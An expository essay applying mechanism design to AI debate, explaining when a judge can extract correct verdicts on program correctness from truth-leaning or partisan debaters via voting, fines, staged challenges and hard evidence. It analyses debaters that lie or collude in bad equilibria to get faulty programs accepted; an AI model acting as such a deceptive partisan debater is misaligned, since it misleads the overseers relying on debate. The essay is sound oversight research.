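A debater is truth-leaning if it wants the correct verdict in every state, and partisan if it wants the same verdict in every state. Suppose one of Alice and Bob is truth-leaning and the other is partisan, but the judge doesn't know which. A partisan Alice wants her program accepted, and a partisan Bob wants it rejected. Both debaters know everything in the table.

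| Program | Truth-leaning debater | Alice wants | Bob wants | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Alice | accept | reject | accept |
| Correct | Bob | accept | accept | accept |
| Faulty | Alice | reject | reject | reject |
| Faulty | Bob | accept | reject | reject |

In two of these states, Alice wants the program accepted and Bob wants it rejected. In the first, the program is correct, Alice is truth-leaning, and Bob would attack any program. In the second, the program is faulty, Bob is truth-leaning, and Alice, its author, would defend any program. The preferences are the same in both states but the correct verdicts are opposite, so no debate by words alone can fully implement the correct verdict under any solution concept. Transfers don't change this if the strengths of the preferences also match.

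A truth-leaning debater who knows the answer, wants the judge to know it and can argue at any length is not enough, because a partisan in the same position could make the same speech. To separate the two states, some debater would need something it could show the judge in one state but not in the other. This is the idea behind the measurability condition for debates with evidence.

In the other two states, the debaters want the same verdict and it is the right one. So the judge can get those cases right, but can't tell which verdict is right when the debaters disagree, which is when a debate would be most useful. Any rule that gives a definite verdict for each pair of preferences is right in at most three of the four states. The judge could do equally well without a debate by always giving the verdict Alice wants, which fails only when the program is faulty and Alice is partisan.

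### Three debaters, at least two of them truth-leaning

Suppose a third debater, Carol, joins, and at least two of the three are truth-leaning. The judge doesn't know which two, and the remaining debater may want anything. At least two debaters want the program accepted if it is correct and rejected if it is faulty, so the majority always wants the correct verdict.

This rule is monotonic. If the program is correct in one state and faulty in another, at least two debaters want acceptance in the first state and at most one does in the second, so at least one debater must prefer "accept" in the first and "reject" in the second. The same argument works in the other direction.

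We can't relax the assumption to one truth-leaning debater out of three, because the debaters could then have the same preferences whether the program is faulty or correct. Alice and Bob might be partisans who want a faulty program accepted while Carol truthfully opposes them, or they might truthfully support a correct program against a partisan Carol. The assumption is also strong for debaters with the same network weights, since they may well share a partisan preference.

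Suppose the judge holds a majority vote among the three debaters. Voting for the verdict one wants is a dominant strategy, since a vote matters only when the other two are split. Yet the vote does not fully implement the correct verdict in Nash equilibrium. If all three debaters vote to accept a faulty program, none of them can change the result alone, so this is an equilibrium even though at least two of them dislike the outcome.

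The failure with a partisan and a truth-leaning debater occurs because the judge wouldn't know whether the program works even if Alice and Bob reported their preferences honestly. Gibbard's theorem about dominant strategies is not the obstacle. In the version that Maskin and Sjostrom give, players may have any strict ranking of the outcomes, and the theorem applies to rules under which at least three different outcomes can arise. If honest reporting is always a dominant strategy under such a rule, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed player always gets their favourite among those outcomes. With two verdicts and an odd number of voters, the theorem doesn't rule out majority rule, under which neither a single voter nor a group acting together can gain by misreporting.

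Questions with three or more possible answers are harder. Maskin and Sjostrom show that if every combination of strict rankings is possible, a social choice function that takes at least three values can be implemented in Nash equilibrium only if it is dictatorial. The correct answer would always have to be the one that a particular debater most wanted. To avoid this result, the designer must be able to rule out some of the preferences the debaters might have.

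### Maskin's mechanism

Majority voting has a bad equilibrium, but a more elaborate mechanism can remove it. *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (Maskin 1999, first circulated in 1977) proves that with three or more players, monotonicity and no veto power are together sufficient for implementation. No veto power means that if all players, or all but one, rank an outcome first, the social choice rule must select it. The example with Carol satisfies this condition because two of the three debaters want the same verdict only when that verdict is correct.

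The proof constructs a mechanism that works for every such rule. In Maskin and Sjostrom's version, each debater announces a full description of the state, a verdict and a whole number from 1 up to the number of debaters. With three debaters, the mechanism runs as follows.

1. If all three announce the same state and the verdict that is right in it, the judge adopts that verdict.
2. If two of them agree and the third dissents, the judge grants the dissenter's verdict only if the dissenter would like it no better than the agreed one in the state that the other two describe. Otherwise the agreed verdict stands.
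3. In all other cases, the judge adds up the three numbers and divides by three. The remainder determines which debater chooses the verdict.

Suppose the program is faulty and all three debaters are truth-leaning, but they all announce that it is correct. Alice can dissent and ask for rejection. According to the others, the program is correct and Alice is truth-leaning, so she would want it accepted. The judge grants her request because it goes against the interest they attribute to her. Alice gains by dissenting, so the false consensus is not an equilibrium.

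Now suppose that the program is correct, Carol is a partisan who wants it rejected, and all three debaters announce this. Carol gains nothing by dissenting, because the others have said that she wants rejection, so the judge ignores her request. The true consensus is therefore an equilibrium. Monotonicity ensures that every false consensus on a wrong verdict has a potential whistle-blower like Alice.

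When the debaters' announcements conflict, at least two of them could each trigger the third rule and choose a number that lets them pick the verdict. If they don't do so in equilibrium, they must already be getting their favourite verdict. By no veto power, a verdict that is the favourite of two of the three debaters is the right one.

### What is wrong with integer games

The numbers serve only to make disagreement unstable. In the integer game, which many proofs in this field use, players may name any whole number, and whoever names the highest gets their favourite outcome. Players who want different outcomes then have no equilibrium, since whoever is losing can always name a higher number. *Implementation in Undominated Strategies* (Jackson, 1992) calls such constructions "tail-chasing". They remove a bad equilibrium by replacing it with a contest that has no solution, and the theory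 cannot predict what players who enter the contest will do. A real debate also could not include an integer game as theorists define it, since any limit on message length also limits how large a number a debater can write.

Jackson also found that implementation in undominated strategies depends heavily on such devices. This kind of implementation assumes only that players avoid a message if another is never worse and sometimes better. Almost any social choice rule can be implemented in this sense if all mechanisms are allowed, but without tail-chasing, the only social choice functions that can be are those for which honest reporting is a dominant strategy.

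Limiting the numbers to 1, 2 and 3, as in the mechanism above, avoids the infinite contest, but the judge can still accept a faulty program in equilibrium. Suppose that the program is faulty, Alice and Bob are truth-leaning, and Carol wants acceptance. In one equilibrium, the three debaters announce different states, with Alice and Bob both describing Carol as wanting rejection and Carol describing both of them correctly. Each debater asks for their favourite verdict and picks a number at random. Each then has a one-in-three chance of being in charge, whatever number they pick, and none gains by making the same announcement as another. The judge therefore accepts the faulty program one time in three. Maskin and Sjostrom's proof does not cover this case because it excludes equilibria in which players randomise.

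In some settings, every finite mechanism has this problem. In *Compellingness in Nash Implementation*, Chatterji, Kunimoto and Ramos (2022) work through an example of Jackson's with two players and four outcomes. The right outcome is *a* in state θ and *c* in state θ′. In both states, player 1 ranks *a* first and *b* second, and is indifferent between *c* and *d*. In θ, player 2 ranks the outcomes *a*, *b*, *d*, *c* from best to worst. In θ′, player 2 ranks *b* first and *a* second, and is indifferent between *c* and *d*. Jackson's mechanism gives each player three messages to choose from.

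| | Player 2: left | Player 2: middle | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: top | *c* | *d* | *d* |
| Player 1: middle | *d* | *a* | *b* |
| Player 1: bottom | *d* | *b* | *a* |

If the players don't randomise, the mechanism works. In θ, both equilibria give *a*. In θ′, none of the four bottom-right cells is an equilibrium, because player 1 would move from *b* to *a* and player 2 from *a* to *b*. The only equilibrium is the top-left cell, which gives *c*. But if each player in θ′ chooses between their last two messages by tossing a fair coin, neither can gain by doing anything else, and the outcome is *a* or *b* with equal probability. Both players prefer either of these to *c*, so it is hard to see why they would play the equilibrium that the designer wants. Jackson proved that every finite mechanism that works without randomisation in this example also has an equilibrium with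 randomisation that both players prefer to *c*.

Chen and colleagues show that a designer who can use lotteries and transfers doesn't need these devices. In their finite mechanism, each player reports their own preferences and a profile of everyone's preferences, and the designer checks the reports against each other. They prove that such a mechanism can implement a social choice function with two or more players exactly when the function is Maskin monotonic. The result covers equilibria in which players randomise, and nobody pays or receives a transfer in equilibrium. If there are at least three players and the function is monotonic even without transfers, as in the example with Carol, the designer can make the transfers outside equilibrium as small as they like.

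So the correct verdict in that example can be implemented without an integer game, but we must assume that a fine of one unit lowers a debater's payoff by exactly one unit, and that all three debaters know the program's condition and each other's preferences.

### The additional conditions for two debaters

AI debate usually has two debaters, and without transfers they need more than monotonicity. Suppose that the equilibrium messages are (*m*_A, *m*_B) in state θ and (*m*′_A, *m*′_B) in state θ′. The rules must also specify an outcome *x* for the case where Alice sends *m*_A and Bob sends *m*′_B. This mismatch could come from Bob departing in θ or from Alice departing in θ′. Neither departure may pay, so the rules need an *x* that satisfies

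*u*_B(*x*, θ) ≤ *u*_B(*f*(θ), θ) and *u*_A(*x*, θ′) ≤ *u*_A(*f*(θ′), θ′).

The mismatched messages must also not form a bad equilibrium in any third state. Moore and Repullo (1990), in *Nash Implementation*, and Dutta and Sen (1991), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Two-Person Nash Implementation*, independently found necessary and sufficient conditions for implementation with two players. Their conditions, like Maskin and Sjostrom's proof, cover only equilibria without randomisation.

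Maskin and Sjostrom prove that when the two players may have any strict rankings of the outcomes, a rule that never selects an outcome if both prefer another can be implemented only if it is a dictatorship. Dutta and Sen use their condition to find restrictions on preferences under which other rules can be implemented.

A variation on the example with one partisan shows how a mismatch can cause problems. As before, one of Alice and Bob is truth-leaning and the other is partisan, but now the partisan wants acceptance, whether that is Alice or Bob. Both debaters then want a correct program accepted, but only one of them wants a faulty program rejected. The preferences now reveal the truth, and the correct verdict is monotonic.

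Even so, no rule without transfers fully implements it. If a program is faulty and only Alice wants it rejected, some equilibrium must give rejection, so Alice must have a message that prevents Bob from obtaining acceptance whatever he says. When only Bob wants rejection, he must have such a message too. If the program is correct but both debaters send these messages, the judge rejects it and neither debater can change the verdict alone, so this is an equilibrium with the wrong verdict.

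A small fine solves the problem. Let each debater approve or veto the program.

| | Bob: approve | Bob: veto |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: approve | accept | reject |
| Alice: veto | reject | reject, both pay a small fine |

A debater who wants acceptance always does better by approving, because approval secures acceptance if the other debater approves and avoids the fine if the other vetoes. Both therefore approve a correct program. If the program is faulty, the partisan approves it and the truth-leaning debater vetoes it. There are no other equilibria, and nobody pays the fine. Any fine above zero works, however much the debaters care about the verdict, as long as they care at all about being fined.

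The scheme relies on one debater being partisan. If both are truth-leaning and the program is faulty, each would rather leave the veto to the other. Suppose rejection is worth 1 to each of them and the fine is 0.1. In one equilibrium, each vetoes with probability 10/11. The judge then accepts the faulty program one time in 121 and fines both debaters 100 times in 121.

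## Debaters who slightly prefer honesty, and staged challenges with fines

A judge who cannot check anything may be able to implement verdicts that are not Maskin monotonic if a debater cares slightly about telling the truth, or if the rules let one debater challenge another in stages. In both cases, the debaters' motives must still vary with the truth in some way.

### A taste for truth that breaks ties

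Dutta and Sen (2011), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, consider mechanisms in which every message includes a report of the state. Let *m* be a message from player *i* that reports the true state θ, *m*′ one that reports a false state, and *m*₋ᵢ the messages of the other players. Player *i* is partially honest if

*u*_i(*g*(*m*, *m*₋ᵢ), θ) ≥ *u*_i(*g*(*m*′, *m*₋ᵢ), θ) implies that *i* strictly prefers *m* to *m*′.

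A partially honest debater tells the truth when lying would gain it nothing. In all other cases it cares only about the outcome, so it will lie for any gain, however small.

One partially honest debater, whoever it is, is enough to fix the majority vote among Alice, Bob and Carol, at least two of whom are truth-leaning. In the bad equilibrium, all three call a faulty program "correct". If Carol is partially honest, she switches to "faulty", because her vote doesn't affect the verdict. Alice and Bob can now each change the verdict by switching, and at least one of them is truth-leaning, so that debater switches too and the judge rejects the program. Majority voting then has no equilibrium with a wrong verdict, even if the debaters randomise.

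The same slight preference for honesty would have no effect under the rule that fines Alice and Bob for disagreeing. It only changes Alice's choice when her options are otherwise equally good, and if both call a faulty program correct, she loses 3 by contradicting Bob. Dutta and Sen point out that their own mechanism works because changing one player's message has little effect on the outcome.

Dutta and Sen prove that, with three or more players of whom at least one is partially honest, a designer can implement every social choice rule that satisfies no veto power. The designer must know that such a player exists but need not know who it is. If all players, or all but one, announce the same state and an outcome that the social choice rule allows in that state, the designer adopts that outcome. Otherwise, the players play an integer game, in which whoever names the highest number chooses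 the outcome. A similar result holds if one particular player is honest only with some small probability. If all players are partially honest and their preferences also satisfy separability, a condition met in standard models of exchange, the designer does not need the integer game, and reporting the true state is a strictly dominant strategy.

The no-veto-power condition is a severe restriction when there are only two verdicts. If nobody is indifferent, at least two of three debaters prefer the same verdict, and the condition requires that verdict to be correct. So if Alice and Bob both want a faulty program accepted, the theorem does not apply, however honest Carol is.

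Small transfers remove this restriction. A debater who gets its favourite verdict would still like a little more money, so no outcome is best for two debaters at once. Kartik and Tercieux model a preference for honesty by assuming that a false report lowers the debater's payoff by an arbitrarily small ε. They prove that, with three or more debaters and small transfers, every social choice function can be implemented if at least one debater in each state has this preference.

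In their model, two states may differ only in what is true, so the result covers three partisans who want every program accepted. These debaters always rank the verdicts the same way, but how they rank combinations of a verdict and a report depends on whether the program is faulty. An honest partisan prefers "accepted, and I called it faulty" to "accepted, and I called it correct" when the program is faulty, and the reverse when it is correct.

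### Eleven statements from three partisans

Dutta and Sen summarise two related results that Matsushima published in 2008. Matsushima assumes that every player loses a little by lying and that the designer can impose small fines. With three or more players who all know the state, the designer can then implement any social choice function by repeated elimination of strictly dominated strategies, which do worse than some other strategy whatever the other players do. His second paper has a similar result for players who do not all know the state.

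A rule with the same elements shows how such a weak preference for honesty can decide a verdict. Alice, Bob and Carol all want every program accepted. Each gains 1 if a program is accepted and loses 0.001 for each false statement they make. Each debater submits eleven statements at once, each either "correct" or "faulty".

1. The first is an opening statement, which has no effect on the verdict.
2. The judge picks a number from 1 to 10 at random and follows the majority of the three statements with that number.
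3. Each debater has a benchmark: Bob's opening statement for Alice, Carol's for Bob, and Alice's for Carol. The judge finds the first number at which anybody contradicts a debater's benchmark, and fines that debater 0.2 if their own statement is among those that do.

Suppose the program is faulty. Alice's opening statement affects neither the verdict nor her own fine, so lying in it would leave her 0.001 worse off with no benefit. All three opening statements are therefore true.

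If another debater says "correct" for statement 1, Alice avoids the fine of 0.2 by saying "faulty". She gives up at most 0.1, because statement 1 decides the verdict only one time in ten. If nobody else says "correct", the other two would outvote her, so she gains nothing by lying. All three therefore say "faulty". The same reasoning then applies to statements 2 through 10 in turn, so the judge rejects the program and nobody pays a fine. The fine can be smaller if there are more statements, as long as it exceeds the weight of a single statement in the verdict.

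This result is remarkable because all three debaters would rather see the faulty program accepted. But each of them has to work through eleven steps of reasoning and trust the others to do the same. Their preference for honesty must also outweigh any other motive that affects their statements. If Bob has to spend effort worth 0.002 to find out whether the program works, he may prefer to guess. A preference for honesty that only breaks ties is even weaker, since any slight wish to agree with Alice would override it.

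Debaters must also be honest about the right facts. *Treading a fine line* (Lombardi and Yoshihara, 2018) weakens the standard of honesty that partially honest players apply. A player can count as honest if she states her own preferences truthfully and gets only some of the other players' rankings right. A debater could likewise be truthful about what it wants but careless in what it says about whether the program works. Whether trained models have any aversion to lying is an empirical question.

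### Honesty with only two debaters

With two debaters, a slight preference for honesty removes the need for monotonicity, but disagreements between their messages remain a problem. Suppose Alice always wants acceptance and Bob always wants rejection. If the judge accepts when Alice says "correct" and Bob says "faulty", Alice can gain by lying about faulty programs, and if the judge rejects, Bob can gain by lying about correct ones. Their preference for honesty prevents neither lie, because it affects a debater's choice only when the outcomes are equally good for them.

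Dutta and Sen find the exact conditions for implementation with two players who are both partially honest and never indifferent between outcomes. For every possible mismatch, the designer must have an outcome that rewards neither player for causing it. If both players have the same favourite among the outcomes the mechanism can produce, that outcome must be right. If only one player is partially honest, a third condition covers outcomes that are one player's favourite overall and the second player's favourite among the limited set the second player can obtain.

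The first condition holds if some outcome is worse for both players than every correct verdict. Rejecting the program and fining both debaters 2 is one such outcome. The rule with fines already used this outcome but gave an honest debater no safe way to object. Dutta and Sen's mechanism adds one. If both debaters plan to call a faulty program correct, Alice can instead report "faulty", mark her message as an objection, and ask for the verdict the judge was going to give. The judge still accepts the program and nobody pays a fine. A partially honest Alice prefers this message, so the false consensus is not an equilibrium.

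In this setting, when both players are partially honest, a rule that never picks an outcome when they both prefer another also no longer has to be dictatorial to be implementable. Many restrictions remain. For example, Dutta and Sen show that no rule that treats the players and the outcomes symmetrically can be implemented when the number of outcomes is even.

### A challenge in three stages

*Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Moore and Repullo, 1988) avoids the need for monotonicity in a different way, which does not require anyone to value honesty. Players move in stages and carry out a threat only if it is in their interest when the time comes. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, each player's plan must be optimal from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never reach.

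Suppose acceptance is worth 1 to Alice if her program is correct and 3 if it is faulty, because she would have to repair a faulty program that the judge rejected. Rejection is worth 0 to her. As in the previous section, Alice values acceptance more when her program is faulty, so the correct verdict is not monotonic even with transfers. Bob wants the program rejected whether or not it works, and rejection is worth 1 to him. Both debaters know whether the program works. The judge uses the following rules.

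1. Alice reports "correct" or "faulty". If she says "faulty", the judge rejects the program and the debate ends.
2. If she says "correct", Bob can agree or challenge. If he agrees, the judge accepts the program. If he challenges, Alice pays a fine of 5.
3. After a challenge, the judge offers to accept the program if Alice pays another 2. If she takes the offer, Bob receives 5. If she declines, the judge rejects the program and Bob pays 5.

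The table gives Alice's payoff first.

| What happens | Verdict | Program correct | Program faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice says "faulty" | reject | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Alice says "correct", Bob agrees | accept | 1, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Bob challenges, Alice declines | reject | −5, −4 | −5, −4 |
| Bob challenges, Alice takes the offer | accept | −6, 5 | −4, 5 |

We solve the game backwards from the last stage. If the program is faulty, Alice would take the offer, because she prefers −4 to −5. Bob would then get 5 from a challenge and 0 from agreeing, so he would challenge. Alice foresees this and says "faulty", which gives her 0 instead of −4. If the program is correct, Alice would decline the offer, so a challenge would leave Bob with −4. He therefore agrees, and Alice can safely say "correct". The judge gives the right verdict in both cases, and nobody pays a fine.

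If the debaters chose their complete plans simultaneously, the faulty program would have a bad Nash equilibrium. Alice would say "correct" and plan to decline any offer, and Bob would agree because a challenge would cost him 5 and gain him only the rejection, worth 1. Subgame perfection rules this out because once Alice had paid the fine, she would do better to take the offer than to decline it as planned.

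Even if Bob wants every program accepted, he earns 6 by challenging a false report and 1 by letting it pass. He will therefore challenge it as long as he cares more about a payment of 5 than about the verdict. The debate game of 2018, by contrast, worked only if Bob wanted to defeat Alice.

The procedure resembles cross-examination, in which one side makes a claim, the other challenges it, and the first must respond. But the judge learns from Alice's choice between two offers, whereas a cross-examiner hopes the witness will say something revealing. Alice could say the same thing about a correct program and a faulty one, but she is willing to pay 2 for acceptance only if the program is faulty.

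This also explains how staged rules can work even when monotonicity fails. Maskin's condition requires someone's ranking of the right outcome to change between the two states. Moore and Repullo need only some pair of outcomes that a player ranks differently in the two states, and the final test can use that pair even if the designer wants neither outcome. In the example, a successful challenge ends with the judge accepting a faulty program, which does no harm as long as the debaters never get that far.

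Moore and Repullo prove that, with three or more players and a divisible good such as money, rules with at most three stages can implement almost any social choice function. With two players, the designer also needs a sufficiently bad outcome. The general constructions are much more complicated than the example and use simultaneous moves and integer games. Moore and Repullo say these constructions are meant to show what is possible, not what is realistic. When payoffs are additive in money, a report, a challenge and a test choice for each player are enough. If there are more than two players, only one other player needs to know each player's preferences.

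### Approximate verdicts, fixed preferences and small doubts

A designer who accepts an occasional wrong verdict can also avoid the limits of monotonicity. Approximate or "virtual" implementation requires the correct outcome only with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. Abreu and Matsushima showed in 1992 that this is possible for a very wide class of rules by repeated elimination of dominated strategies. Their mechanism resembles the eleven statements above, but uses a small random test instead of a preference for honesty. For example, in one case out of 100 the judge could ignore the debate and act on Alice's opening statement, rejecting the program if she said "correct", or accepting it and charging her 2 if she said "faulty". With the values in the staged example, this gives her a reason to tell the truth. But when she does, the test produces the wrong verdict, and Kartik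 and Tercieux object that virtual implementation permits rare outcomes that are arbitrarily far from the desired one. People may also fail to follow the long chain of reasoning. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014), in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, cite an experiment in which versions with 8 and 12 stages did worse than one with four, even though the four-stage version did not give players the right incentives.

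Neither staged nor approximate rules help if the debaters' preferences over outcomes are the same whether a program is correct or faulty, because both cases produce the same game. If acceptance were worth 1 to Alice whether or not her program worked, she would decline the offer at stage 3 in both cases, so Bob would never challenge her and the judge would accept every program. Without evidence, only a motive attached to the report itself, such as a dislike of lying, could separate the two cases.

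Staged rules also depend on the debaters being certain of the state. Suppose half of all programs are faulty, Alice misreads one program in 100, and Bob independently misreads one in 1,000. If Alice always reports what she has read, Bob knows what she has read when she says "correct". Her response to a challenge cannot depend on his reading, which she hasn't seen, so he expects the same response whatever he has read. Unless they randomise, he therefore challenges either all of her "correct" reports or none. If he challenges them all, Alice does better to call every program faulty, and if he challenges none, she can call every program correct.

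There is also an equilibrium in which Alice calls every program correct and Bob never challenges. If she has read a program as faulty and Bob unexpectedly challenges her, she may conclude that he read it as correct and challenged by mistake. Since he is the more reliable reader, she now thinks there is only a 9% chance that the program is faulty, so acceptance is worth about 1.18 to her and she refuses to pay 2 for it. Bob would then have to pay 5, so he doesn't challenge. Her inference is strange, but Bob's behavior never contradicts it because he never challenges in this equilibrium. Making both error rates a thousand times smaller barely changes the 9%.

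The problem is general, because Maskin monotonicity becomes necessary again if such mechanisms must also work when information is almost complete. Kartik and Tercieux cite Chung and Ely (2003) and 2012 work by Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues for this result. A staged debate about a non-monotonic verdict may therefore work when both debaters are certain but fail when they are 99.9% sure.

### Staged challenges in the laboratory

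In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues found that Moore and Repullo's mechanism failed to produce truthful reports in a substantial number of cases, even when people knew the state exactly. In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) attribute much of this failure to retaliation.

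Their subjects, students at the University of Melbourne, played as buyers and sellers. The seller could spend 30 to make a good worth 120 to the buyer, or spend 120 to make one worth 260. Both players knew the good's value. The buyer then announced a value *v* between 100 and 300, in steps of 20, and the price was 70 + 0.75(*v* − 100). The seller could accept this price or challenge the announcement. After a challenge, the buyer immediately paid a fine of 250 and received an offer to buy the good for *v* + 5. If the buyer took the offer, the seller received the 250. If the buyer refused, there was no trade and the seller also paid 250. Each subject played ten rounds, with a new partner each time.

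Suppose the good is worth 260. A truthful buyer pays 190, and both players earn 70. A buyer who announces 240 pays only 175 if the seller does not challenge. If the seller challenges, the buyer should accept the offer at 245, which is 15 less than the good is worth. The seller should therefore challenge, and the buyer should tell the truth from the start.

Counts in Fehr, Powell and Wilkening's online appendix (2021) imply that buyers announced the true value in only 157 of 460 cases (34%). In the appendix's data, they slightly understated it in 54% of cases after high effort and 61% after low effort. When buyers announced a value of 240 after high effort, sellers challenged them only 18% of the time. Sellers had good reason to hesitate, because buyers refused 80% of the offers that followed a challenge.

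In this example, refusing costs the buyer 15 and the seller 745, the difference between receiving 495 and paying 250. So a buyer who would give up slightly more than two cents to make the seller lose a dollar will refuse. Similarly, once Alice has paid the fine of 5 in the three-stage debate, declining the offer costs her 1 and Bob 9. The designer can't make the offer much more attractive, because it must still be a bad deal for a buyer who told the truth. The gain from accepting it therefore cannot exceed the gap between one possible announcement and the next.

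Retaliation seems to explain the refusals better than simple mistakes do, since confused buyers would also have accepted many offers they should have refused. The players' beliefs also fit retaliation better. After high effort, 82% of buyers thought sellers were unlikely to challenge an announcement of 240 or would never do so, and most sellers who faced a small lie expected the buyer to refuse the offer.

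Fehr and colleagues tried two other versions with the same structure. One lowered all initial prices by 20, which gave the buyer more to gain from avoiding a challenge, and the other reduced the fine. In a second set of ten rounds, either player could opt out of the mechanism beforehand.

| Version | Truthful announcements | Offers refused | Pairs that kept the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34% | 80% | fewer than half |
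| Lower prices | 49% | 75–80% after understatements | 35% |
| Lower fine | 34.5% | 65% after small understatements | 36% |

With lower prices, sellers challenged 58% of the announcements of 240 that followed high effort, and small lies became much rarer. But many buyers overstated the value, apparently because they feared that even a truthful announcement would be challenged. In the first five rounds, a pair lost 7.9 on average, although it could have earned 90 without the mechanism. With the lower fine, many buyers announced very low values and then took the offer.

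A more thorough redesign uses the seller's desire to retaliate. Both players announce the value at the same time. If they disagree, the seller pays a fine and then decides whether to challenge. A seller who told the truth but was fined because the buyer lied resents it and is more willing to challenge. Fehr and colleagues report high rates of truth-telling and efficiency with this mechanism. They prove in an appendix that truth-telling is an equilibrium for a wider range of retaliatory preferences than under the original rules. But they also give a case in which every equilibrium of the original rules is truthful, while the new rules have an equilibrium in which buyer and seller announce the same false value.

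## Debate with evidence, for any bounded payoffs

A preference for honesty and a staged challenge both rely on motives that vary with the truth. If Alice and Bob lack such motives, a judge who hears only words cannot tell a correct program from a faulty one. The judge can do much better if a debater can show evidence that exists only when the program is faulty, such as an input on which it fails.

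### A bounty for a failing input

Suppose that whenever a program is faulty, Bob knows an input on which it gives the wrong answer, and that the judge can run the program on that input and see that the answer is wrong. The judge accepts the program unless Bob shows it such an input. If he does, the judge rejects the program and pays him 2. Bob also gets a payoff from the verdict itself, *v*(accept) or *v*(reject). Each can be any number from 0 to 1, and both may depend on whether the program works.

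If the program is faulty, Bob compares

*v*(reject) + 2 ≥ 2 for exhibiting the input with *v*(accept) ≤ 1 for keeping quiet.

If the program is incorrect, Bob gains at least 1 by exhibiting a failing input, even if he wants the program accepted. If the program is correct, Bob has no failing input to exhibit, so the judge accepts. The verdict is right whether Bob wants to win, wants every program accepted or doesn't care, and the judge doesn't need to know which. Bob can decide what to do without predicting what anyone else will do, and Alice isn't needed.

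Any bounty above 1 would work. With a bounty of 0.5, a Bob who gets 1 from acceptance and 0 from rejection would keep quiet.

The drawback is that the judge pays 2 for every faulty program. Bob now profits from faults, so if he can influence how Alice writes her programs, he would want her to write worse ones.

With Bob alone, the judge cannot always reach the right verdict without paying. *Implementation with partial provability* (Ben-Porath and Lipman, 2012) gives the general argument. If a rule without payments accepts correct programs, Bob can get a faulty one accepted by withholding the failing input and otherwise acting as he would if the program were correct. He will do this if he prefers acceptance. With a second debater, the judge can get the right verdict without paying.

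### Evidence structures and measurability

Ben-Porath and Lipman define hard evidence as a message that a player can send only in some states, so sending it proves that the true state is one of those. We can label each article of evidence with the set *E* of states in which the player has it. Under this labelling, the true state always belongs to *E*, because nobody can prove something false, and a player who has the article in one state in *E* has it in all of them. An article refutes state *s*′ if *s*′ is not in *E*. An evidence structure lists which articles each player has in each state.

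If the program is faulty, Bob has a failing input with the label {faulty}, but if it is correct, he has only the label {correct, faulty}, which proves nothing. This asymmetry is typical. In Ben-Porath and Lipman's example, a person who can play the piano can prove it by playing, but a person who can't play is unable to prove that by hitting wrong notes, since a pianist could hit them too.

The judge cannot compel a debater to produce evidence, because the judge doesn't know whether the evidence exists. A fine for producing no evidence would also penalize a debater who had none.

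An evidence structure is normal if players can always present everything they have in one message. What player *i* can prove in state *s* then comes down to a single article, the intersection of all the articles that *i* has:

*E*\*_i(*s*) = ⋂ *E*, taken over every *E* that *i* has in state *s*.

Banerjee and colleagues call this the player's tightest evidence. A limit on how much a debater can show may break this assumption.

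A social choice function *f* is measurable if *f*(*s*) = *f*(*s*′) whenever every player has the same evidence in *s* and *s*′. So if the right verdict differs between two states, some player's evidence must differ too. When preferences do not depend on the state, *f* must be measurable to be implemented, because two states with the same evidence produce the same game. Debate by words alone fails for the same reason.

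Banerjee and colleagues prove that, with two or more players, normal evidence and transfers, a game form can implement a social choice function for every profile of bounded utilities if and only if the function is measurable. Each player only has to name a state and present one article of evidence. In every equilibrium, the outcome is right and nobody pays or receives anything.

Measurability allows the designer to choose a different outcome for a state even if only one player ever has evidence, and only in that state. The player with the evidence need not want to show it, and there need not be evidence against every lie.

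### The firm and the environmental organisation

Banerjee and colleagues illustrate their mechanism with a government that must decide on a development project. It wants to allow the project if the threat to the environment is low, shrink it if the threat is medium and scrap it if the threat is high. A construction firm and an environmental organisation both know the threat level. The firm always wants the largest project and the organisation the smallest. The evidence consists of discoveries of environmental damage.

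| | Low threat | Medium threat | High threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decision | allow | shrink | scrap |
| Firm can prove | nothing | "not low" | "not low" and "high" |
| Organisation can prove | nothing | nothing | "high" |

Suppose the threat is medium. If the organisation says it is low, the firm can prove otherwise, so the lie is other-refutable. If the firm says it is low, only the firm itself has evidence against the claim, so the lie is self-refutable. If either says the threat is high, nobody can prove otherwise, so the lie is nonrefutable.

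The mechanism must remove all of these lies without knowing what either player wants, so it must also work when the organisation wants the project to go ahead. Each player claims a threat level and submits evidence. The government follows the firm's claim, even though the firm is not impartial. A claim has full support if both players have proved at least as much as they could if the claim were true. The table gives the four transfers for two players, scaled so that any change in the decision is worth less than 1 to either player.

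| Transfer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Refutation payment | a player whose claim the other's evidence refutes, unless each refutes the other | 5, to the other player |
| Support fine | a player whose claim lacks full support | 2 |
| Matching fine | a player for whom the two claims imply different evidence | 1 |
| Disclosure fine | both players, if any claim lacks full support | the share of states that the payer's evidence leaves open |

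If the organisation says "low", the firm will prove "not low", because doing so improves its position by 5. The organisation can avoid the resulting loss by telling the truth. At worst, switching to the truth costs it less than 1 through the decision, 2 in support fines, 1 in matching fines and less than 1 in disclosure fines. The total is less than 5, so the organisation never says "low".

No evidence refutes a player who says "high", but full support for this claim would require both players to prove that the threat is high, and neither can. The liar therefore pays the support fine of 2. The disclosure fine also gives both players a reason to show all their evidence. For example, the firm lowers its own fine from 1 to 2/3 by proving "not low". Once both players have shown all their evidence, the claim "medium" has full support. Switching to "medium" saves the liar the fine of 2 and costs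 less than 1 through the decision and at most 1 through the matching fine.

So the missing evidence reveals a lie that no evidence can refute. This works in general because, if nothing available in the true state refutes a false claim, at least one player would have had more evidence had the claim been true.

The only remaining lie is the firm's claim that the threat is low. The organisation says "medium", and this claim has full support only if the firm proves "not low". The firm would pay a disclosure fine of 1 if it withheld this proof, so it shows the proof even while claiming that the threat is low. It still pays the matching fine of 1, because the organisation's claim implies that the firm can prove "not low", while the firm's own claim implies that it can prove nothing. If the firm switches to "medium", it avoids this fine, and the change in the decision lowers its payoff by less than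 1.

The rules do not punish the firm directly for contradicting itself, because the firm could avoid such a punishment by hiding its evidence, which the rest of the mechanism depends on. Banerjee and colleagues say they deliberately put the evidence first whenever something is wrong with the messages.

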